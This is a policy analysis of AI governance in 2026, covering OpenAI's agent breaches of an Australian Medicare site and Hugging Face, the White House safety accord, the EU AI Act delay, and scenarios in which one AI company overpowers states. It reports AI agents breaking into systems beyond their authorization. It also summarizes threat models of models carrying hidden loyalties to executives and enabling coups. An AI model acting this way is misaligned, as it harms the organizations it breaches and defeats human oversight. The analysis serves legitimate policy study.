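| When OpenAI knew | By August 12 | Unclear, but by September 25 |
| When the government learned | September 11, from an email sent the day before | Unclear; OpenAI went public on September 25 |
| What the agents obtained | Public and non-public files | Public information |

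The American cases were therefore much less serious than the Australian one. But Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI looked for it and reported it, and there is no sign that the American agencies noticed anything first either.

### What Australia could do to OpenAI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and said he had told Altman it was unacceptable. His government ordered a review. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

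Australia's Criminal Code already prohibits unauthorized access to restricted data, and it can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia. Proving guilt would be difficult because the offense requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Prosecutors could attribute intent to OpenAI if they proved that its culture encouraged or tolerated the crime.

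The review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offense for this reason. A company could be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, even if nobody at the company intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024. A new offense would probably not apply to the June breach, because criminal laws rarely apply retroactively.

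OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could punish developers for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

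By December Australia had an apology, a task force and a plan, but the plan did not yet bind anyone. Under the recommendation on incident reports, the government would only "consider" making them mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations have no start date. The government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

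### Why the home state has more leverage

Even a strict Australian law would be hard to enforce against a company based in California. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' penalties, so Australia could count on enforcing the law only against the money and staff that OpenAI keeps within Australia's reach. It could also threaten to ban ChatGPT, but a ban would hurt the many Australians who use it.

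A ban would also do little about the problem that started the dispute. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one that OpenAI had never sold. Even if OpenAI withdrew from Australia entirely, its agents could still reach Australian websites from American data centers. Only the United States can send inspectors into those data centers or order the staff to shut an agent down.

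Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies have more weight in AI than middle powers such as Canada. She supports this partly by comparing Nvidia's stock market value with the annual output of Germany and Japan. The comparison overstates Nvidia's power, because it sets the value of a whole company against what a country produces in one year. The Medicare case is better evidence, although Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor. His government had little reason to try its harshest measures, and it might have got more from OpenAI if the attack had closed hospitals.

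The home state has much more leverage but must choose to use it. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline because of a flaw in their safeguards. In September it learned that OpenAI's agents had used one of the department's websites without permission, but no comparable order against OpenAI became public. The limited harm, OpenAI's better relations with the administration, or both may explain the difference.

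### What the companies signed

The pact's official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies' signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a developer should set up:

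1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports from the other three layers.

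No government office receives the audits. A board committee's usefulness depends on who chooses the board. Musk can choose most of the directors at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may not press hard when an auditor criticizes that executive's decisions. Still, the audits would create a written record that a court could later order the company to hand over.

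The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be, according to Görgen. A broken promise can still sometimes have legal effects, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Singh (2026) reports in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document* that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. The Super Intelligence Force he announced in October may have come from that idea.

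The accord would have helped Australia only in part. Better monitoring might have caught the agent in June, eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI employees had warned of inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face hack, and that managers had told them testing had to move quickly. A board committee with its own source of reports might have taken such a warning more seriously. But after recording the breach, OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Australia, and none of the four layers requires a developer to notify a victim or a government.

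California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but it probably would not have required one here either. It covers incidents such as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that dangerously deceive their developers. The agent's theft of some files from a statistics website does not obviously fit any of those.

### The planned standards authority

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to plan their own organization, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen reports that they aim to launch it by early 2027 and that its tasks would include defining how developers report incidents. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but it is unclear whether they would do so through the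 new authority.

The companies know the technology best and can write technical standards faster than Congress can. American nuclear operators did something similar after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they founded an institute that inspects and grades power plants. But a federal regulator can also shut those plants down, so an operator that ignores the institute risks a shutdown as well as its colleagues' disapproval. The AI authority would have no such regulator behind it. OpenAI's record also weakens the case for letting developers write the reporting rules. Days after it notified Australia, it published a reporting protocol whose list of incidents left out the Medicare breach.

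The authority could break antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Standards are often legal because they can make products safer and more compatible. But in the 1980s a group of steel companies packed a safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied. In 1978 the Court had rejected a professional society's argument that public safety justified a ban on competitive bidding.

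An agreement on how to report incidents would therefore be fairly safe. An agreement to delay new models or use less computing power would be much riskier, because it would resemble an agreement among competitors to limit output. A standard that only the largest developers could afford to meet would raise the same problem as the vote against plastic pipes.

Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, since each company may have its own reasons for wanting a slowdown. There is also little sign that AI development is slowing. OpenAI unveiled many new products on the day of the White House signing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"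 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the private meetings about the standards authority would be an obvious place for the subscribers' lawyers to look for evidence.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which Trump's signature on the accord does not provide. The Defense Production Act offers some antitrust protection to companies that join a formally approved voluntary agreement for national defense, and the government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the companies would need the government's approval, Washington has some additional leverage and could attach conditions that the September accord lacks.

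### Whether the accord was capture

Görgen argues that developers who had lost control of their agents won the right to police themselves. It would be hard to prove that this was capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the pact weakened no existing rule and added some recommendations. A critic could reply that the public interest called for binding rules after the intrusions, so a voluntary pact was a victory for the industry. But nobody has shown that the companies persuaded Trump to keep it voluntary.

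Some of the companies were asking for more than the accord. Amodei gave John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before the signing, and called the accord only "a start". Developers had also asked for rules at the United Nations Security Council that month. Such requests can be insincere, since a company loses nothing by calling for regulation it expects never to pass. Proposing specific provisions to the senator who controls the Senate's agenda is riskier, because he might act on them. But the companies did not all want the same thing, and Amodei's suggestions are little evidence of what Meta or Nvidia wanted.

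Duball calls the accord a stopgap until federal legislation. The text leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this. But Trump continued to oppose legislation, and Johnson said an earlier House report's ideas for AI laws had been "rendered obsolete". The accord could still prove to be a stopgap if a later Congress makes the audits compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would.

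The simplest explanation is that Trump got the light oversight he wanted. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. This fits Lindblom's argument that a government eager for investment will favor business without being asked. Advisers with ties to the industry, such as David Sacks, may have helped form Trump's views, so the industry may still have had influence. But if the light oversight depends on Trump's preference, the companies have won nothing lasting, because he could change his mind and the next president could disagree.

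Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. If he meant it, he left oversight to the companies partly because he thought the government lacked the technical capacity for it. That is a weak reason, because CAISI and the National Security Agency were already testing frontier models for his administration.

By early December no federal law had made the accord binding, and the government had not publicly penalized OpenAI for the intrusions. The first legal test may come from a private lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face incident. It argues that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If the court agrees, developers could be liable in their home state for break-ins that no employee ordered, and OpenAI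 would have to obey the judgment, which might not be true of an Australian one.

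## The European Union's postponement of its AI rules

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to American developers that sell in Europe. But on July 27, 2026, six days before most of its rules for high-risk AI were due to start, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months. Technology companies had lobbied for a delay, and they had a reasonable argument for one, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

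### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Some are high-risk because they are used for tasks such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or controlling borders. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, make sure the systems are accurate, keep records and allow human oversight. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

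Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must document the models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

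The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3 percent for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For practices that the Act bans, fines can reach 7 percent or €35 million.

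The office's staffing is less certain. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says the Commission should give the office adequate resources and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but does not specify how many.

### How the delay became law

The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, as part of a larger package to simplify digital law. In late April 2026, talks between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, broke down over AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29.

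| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2, 2026 |

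Some systems could escape the high-risk duties for much longer than 16 months. If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. AI companies update their products often, which should limit this exemption, but a longer delay lets more products qualify.

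The amendment also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write similar AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. This change probably benefits manufacturers of industrial equipment, many of them European, more than frontier AI developers.

Other changes made the law stricter. The nudification ban covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps designed for this purpose, and to general image generators if such images are foreseeable and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office also gained sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer might welcome having one regulator instead of 27, but that regulator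 can now inspect its premises and order it to withdraw a product.

### Who asked for a delay

American companies were among the most direct in calling for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes Meta as calling it "critical" to pause the AI Act's implementation and enforcement. CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, wanted the Act delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards were available. DigitalEurope, whose members include European and American companies, asked for the same delay for the rules on high-risk AI.

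European companies had their own reasons for wanting a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause. European banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, also welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

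Some governments also wanted more time. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two advocacy groups that oppose corporate influence, say the Trump administration backed the companies' campaign. JD Vance, the American vice president, had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

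The official reason for the delay was that the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what counted as adequate risk management and might have had to redo the work later. The governments that approved the postponement were partly responsible for the missing authorities, since setting them up was their job.

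### What the lobbying records show

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to the two campaign groups' analysis of the EU's lobbying register. The ten largest technology companies spend more than the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars combined (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). Meta spends the most, at more than €10 million, though it spends much more in Washington.

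Like the American totals, these figures are not limited to AI. Companies also estimate the amounts themselves.

Meeting records show that Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, but only once in the whole previous five-year term. Four of the meetings took place in one week of December 2025, shortly after the Commission published its proposal, and most of these were about the wider Digital Omnibus package. Parliament required all its members to publish such meetings only from late 2023, and the far right won more seats in 2024, but these changes can hardly explain the whole increase. Far-right parties supported the Commission's plans, so Meta was probably working more to strengthen a majority than to change minds.

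In *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, Transparency International EU objects that one of Parliament's lead negotiators did not declare earlier work at Meta as a possible conflict of interest. The complaint probably concerns the companion bill on data protection, not the AI amendment.

### What the companies got

In January 2026, before Parliament and the Council had changed the text, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a comparison of eight of the Commission's proposed changes to digital law with the industry's written demands. Seven closely matched those demands, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). On the AI Act, the final law gave the companies less than the Commission had proposed.

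| Demand | Made by | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards appear | DigitalEurope | Delay of almost a year and a half | Delay to fixed dates |
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | No | No |
| End registration of systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Yes | Registration kept, with less information |
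| Let developers of any AI use sensitive personal data to correct bias | Google | Yes | Yes, where strictly necessary |

The fixed dates matter because they apply even if the standards are late again. Under DigitalEurope's version, each delay to the standards, which companies help to write, would have delayed the law as well.

Registration matters because the Act lets a company decide for itself that its hiring or credit system is not high-risk. Outsiders learn of that decision from the public register, and regulators can then ask the company for its reasoning.

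Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the wider package too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the AI Act excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

### A count of capture in the press

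*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports to document the industry's influence on AI regulation. It defines 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying, bribery and the revolving door to exaggerating what AI can do and complaining publicly that rules are unfair. It records 249 instances in 100 articles. The most frequent kinds were influence over public discourse and evasion of the law, which includes breaking privacy or copyright law and interpreting it in contentious ways.

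They took 25 of the articles from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news about AI regulation. To find the other 75, they searched Google News around four events: the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They kept only Reuters articles with relevant words in the title, such as "openai", "antitrust" or "regulat", which reduced the results from 24,629 to 683. They then selected 181 by hand and sampled 75 of those, spread across the periods.

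Two researchers read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly the same for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. The method is legitimate, but with so much initial disagreement, another team could easily reach a total far from 249.

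The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The forum's members were looking for examples of capture, which would make lobbying seem more common than it is. Reuters' coverage could make it seem rarer, because much lobbying happens in private and never becomes news.

Even a perfect count could not show that influence changed a law, because the study does not record whether the company got what it wanted and has no comparison group of decisions in which companies did not use these tactics. Some of the mechanisms can also appear when regulation is working. For example, a report that a regulator fined a company for violating privacy law could count as an instance of evasion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture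 occurs or what causes it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which would need evidence about outcomes.

The study provides little evidence about the postponement because its latest articles date from March 2025, eight months before the Commission's proposal. It does show that complaints about "red tape" and calls for "simplification" were already common in coverage of AI regulation. The Commission later used similar language for its own plans. It may have adopted the industry's view, or the Commission and the industry may both have been responding to Europe's weak economic growth.

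### Whether the postponement was capture

Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires an industry to have deliberately and effectively caused a shift away from the public interest. The AI Act's stated purposes include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which provides a public standard for judging whether such a shift occurred. The postponement, which the industry had deliberately sought, reduced that protection for more than a year.

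It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the delay. Legislators might have postponed the rules even if no company had asked, because standards and national authorities were missing. But late standards don't explain why the rules for high-risk uses were postponed by 16 months rather than six. The Good Lobby complains that the Commission skipped an impact assessment, which would normally have compared such alternatives. The industry could also have helped make the standards late. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found companies had outsized influence over the standards, but nobody has shown that the companies deliberately slowed the work.

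The registration proposal is stronger evidence of industry influence. The Commission wanted to remove a duty that the industry disliked, and the lack of technical standards did not justify this, because companies can fill in a registration form without them. The Commission may, however, have thought the paperwork pointless. Parliament and the Council kept the duty, which suggests that the industry had more influence over the Commission than over the legislature.

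The case is weaker evidence about frontier developers than about companies in general. The postponed duties fall mainly on makers of hiring tools, credit software and medical devices. Google and Microsoft sell some such products, but the rules specific to frontier models stayed in force despite Meta's request and the European companies' letter.

Those rules might have been stricter without earlier lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that negotiators severely weakened the duties on general-purpose models during a 36-hour session in December 2023. At the time, Cédric O, a well-connected former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. Judging the industry's influence on the AI Act fairly would require comparing the early drafts with the law, as well as the law with its amendment.

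### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received the questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some concerned the safety of advanced models and others copyright and transparency. Companies can be fined for misleading answers.

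On September 11, after that summer's intrusions by AI agents, a Commission spokesman said providers had to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall their models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the hacking of Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

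The AI Office can already do more than Australia could, because an existing law lets it demand answers. But by early December it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. A recall, like an Australian ban on ChatGPT, would hurt customers as well as the developer, and the developer might respond by withholding its next model from Europe. The threat of a fine is probably more credible, because the Commission could fine a developer without taking the model away from its customers.

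Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the intrusions, probably in part because it regulates models that developers put on the European market, and OpenAI's agent escaped from an internal test. If the Act does not cover models that have not been put on the market, it has the same gap as the American export order of June, which left a developer free to use its best AI internally.

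## If one developer pulls far ahead

A developer's freedom to use its best AI internally would matter much more if that AI became far better than everyone else's. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that such a developer could grow too powerful for even its own government to control. This has not happened, so both sides rely on reasoning, forecasts and the companies' current finances.

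### How a company could come to overpower a state

Cotra, an AI researcher, starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI already finds so many flaws in software that developers need AI to fix them in time. Auditors may need it to catch fraud too fast and subtle for people to follow, and police may need it against drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually, every country's armed forces would rely on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

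Relying on AI does not have to mean relying on one company. Cotra writes that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But this could change in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does most AI research itself. A company that was a few months ahead when the explosion began might soon have AI so much more capable that no other system could defend against it.

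The leading company could sell its AI to the whole government, leaving the police and the armed forces dependent on a single supplier. Cotra writes that if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company could instead keep the AI to itself and use it as a vast superintelligent workforce, perhaps to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

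The claim that defenders need AI is well supported for software. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing because it expected attackers to have models like Mythos before long. The claim is still a prediction for drones, fraud and propaganda. Defenders don't always need AI as good as the attacker's, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and they can disconnect some systems from the internet.

Using AI to speed up AI research is a publicly stated commercial goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that AI improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Its plan does not show how fast research would go if it succeeded.

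### What a three-month lead could become

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, with one three months ahead. The leader then reaches a point where its AI makes its research ten times faster. Three months later the follower reaches the same point and speeds up by the same amount. The table measures progress from that point, in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
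|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The three-month lead becomes 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress at the old pace. A developer that far behind in December 2026 would be offering a model from June 2024, when Anthropic's newest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap stops growing after the third month because both developers then move at the same speed.

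If research ran only twice as fast, the same lead would be worth six months. However quickly AI can think of experiments, running them takes time on scarce chips, which limits the speed-up. The follower could also shorten the lead by hiring the leader's staff or training on answers from the leader's model. But if each new model sped up research further, the gap would keep growing.

Throughout the example, the follower stays three calendar months behind, so it matches each of the leader's abilities within three months. That is long enough for a cyberattack but probably too short to design, test and manufacture a new weapon, unless AI also speeds up factories. A government can also act in that time. In June, Anthropic's newest models were offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter. A leader that wanted to overpower its government would therefore have to move very fast, hide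 its actions or hold its rivals back.

### Exclusive access and hidden loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines how a few people might use advanced AI to gain political power. It points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all their jobs and obeyed one person would remove that check.

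Exclusive access means that only a few people at a developer or in government can use AI that surpasses the best experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power until they were able to stage a coup. This is the danger in Cotra's case of a company that keeps its best AI to itself.

A model with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve the law and the public but secretly work for one person or a small group. It might pass a buyer's security tests and act on its loyalty only once it was in use. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI developers, especially if AI has replaced most of the staff. A chief executive could then tell the AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without anyone else knowing.

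There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this, and at present it would be hard to keep secret. Anthropic, for example, had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and many of them joined because of its safety mission. But employees become less of a safeguard for the public as AI takes over their work.

Ordinary shareholders are a weaker check. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

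### Estimates of the danger

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Someone who thought there was only an even chance of both would halve the figure.

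These numbers combine the author's "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Nobody can check them against past cases, because there are none. They are more useful for comparing the ways it could happen than for estimating how likely it is.

Routes that involve only the leaders of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. The essay's main reason for not putting this higher is that the company's own government could notice its growing power and would have the means to stop it.

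The June order supports the claim that the government has the means to act, although Anthropic chose to obey and had no AI that could have helped it resist. It is less clear that the government would see the danger in time, because most of what officials know about unreleased models comes from the developers. Still, an intelligence explosion would need huge amounts of electricity and chips, which are hard to hide, so a government might see that something big was happening without knowing what the AI could do.

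A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks the government is more likely to nationalize AI companies, partly or fully. The president's staff might then decide which models to release and what goals to train into them. Nationalization would keep a company from overpowering the state, but would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### A head of government and a company together

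Most of the danger in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The second route does not require the company to overcome its government, because it is working with the head of that government.

In an alliance, a president and the company would each provide what the other lacks. The president commands the armed forces and can tell prosecutors and regulators to leave the company alone. The company can supply AI to replace officials and soldiers who would refuse an unlawful order. Courts, legislators, voters and the company's staff could still resist, but they would have less power if the government no longer needed people's cooperation to function.

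A company could also refuse to take part. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. The Pentagon could not replace a developer that was far ahead with a rival, so that developer's refusal would be a much better safeguard. Its consent would also be much more dangerous.

Such an alliance might at first look like normal cooperation, since governments have good reasons to buy AI and consult the people who build it. A clearer warning sign would be government AI that answers to the president personally, or a president who keeps courts and legislators from finding out whom it obeys.

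Power could also shift without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, described a slower shift in which voters grow richer and elect whoever offers them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which companies use economic power to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them more economic power. Both scenarios are closer to capture than to outgrowing the state, because the government keeps its power but uses it for the companies.

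### How long until a company matches federal revenue

A company might also outgrow a state through wealth. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The US government took in $5.40 trillion, about 79 times as much, in the fiscal year that ended in September, according to *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (Reuters, 2026).

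If revenue grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(1 + growth rate)

If a company doubles its revenue every year, its growth rate is 1 and the wait is log(79.4) ÷ log(2) = 6.3 years. Federal revenue also grows, which lengthens the wait slightly. It rose 3 percent in the last fiscal year.

| Anthropic's yearly growth | Years to reach $5.40 trillion | Years if federal revenue grows 3% a year |
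|---|---|---|
| About 1,110%, as in the past year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| About 367%, the third-quarter pace sustained for a year | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 18.8 |

The growth rate matters far more than the exact target. The government spent $7.40 trillion, much more than it took in, but using that figure as the target would add less than six months to the time a company that doubles every year needs to reach it.

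The first two rows are unlikely to last. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If the growth rate kept falling by about two-thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the government collects. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. But he attributes part of the slowdown to OpenAI's strong models, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million.

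The target of $5.40 trillion in revenue would equal between 4 and 5 percent of the world's economic output. No company now earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. An intelligence explosion might make revenue that large possible, but a developer with close competitors would probably have to cut its prices long before reaching it.

### Why equal revenue would not mean equal power

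A developer spends most of what it earns. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), which describes an earlier draft of the IPO prospectus, reports that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing commitments.

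A developer with revenue of $5.40 trillion and a 15 percent profit margin, equal to Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, would make $810 billion before tax. The 21 percent federal corporate tax would take about $170 billion and leave $640 billion, less than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. A developer without serious competitors could charge more and keep more of its revenue as profit, but Congress could also raise the tax.

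Taxing AI companies could make a government richer but also more dependent on them, which would give it a reason not to hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by AI profits, rather than by its citizens' work, would have little incentive to represent those citizens.

Shortages of chips and electricity would slow growth. If they limited Anthropic's revenue to doubling every year, instead of growing at its third-quarter pace, the wait in the table would rise from 2.8 years to 6.3. Governments can worsen the shortages by restricting chip sales or refusing permits for data centers and power lines.

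A government could also cut off much of the developer's revenue, and so do it serious damage, through orders to a few other companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reports, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter.

Money alone would not let an American developer defy Washington. A developer's offices, data centers and bank accounts are in territory that states police. The East India Company used Indian taxes to pay for an army half a world away from Parliament, but an American developer would have to raise its army next to the US military.

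If campaign spending buys political influence, a developer could help capture a government long before it could outgrow one. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026 equals about ten hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

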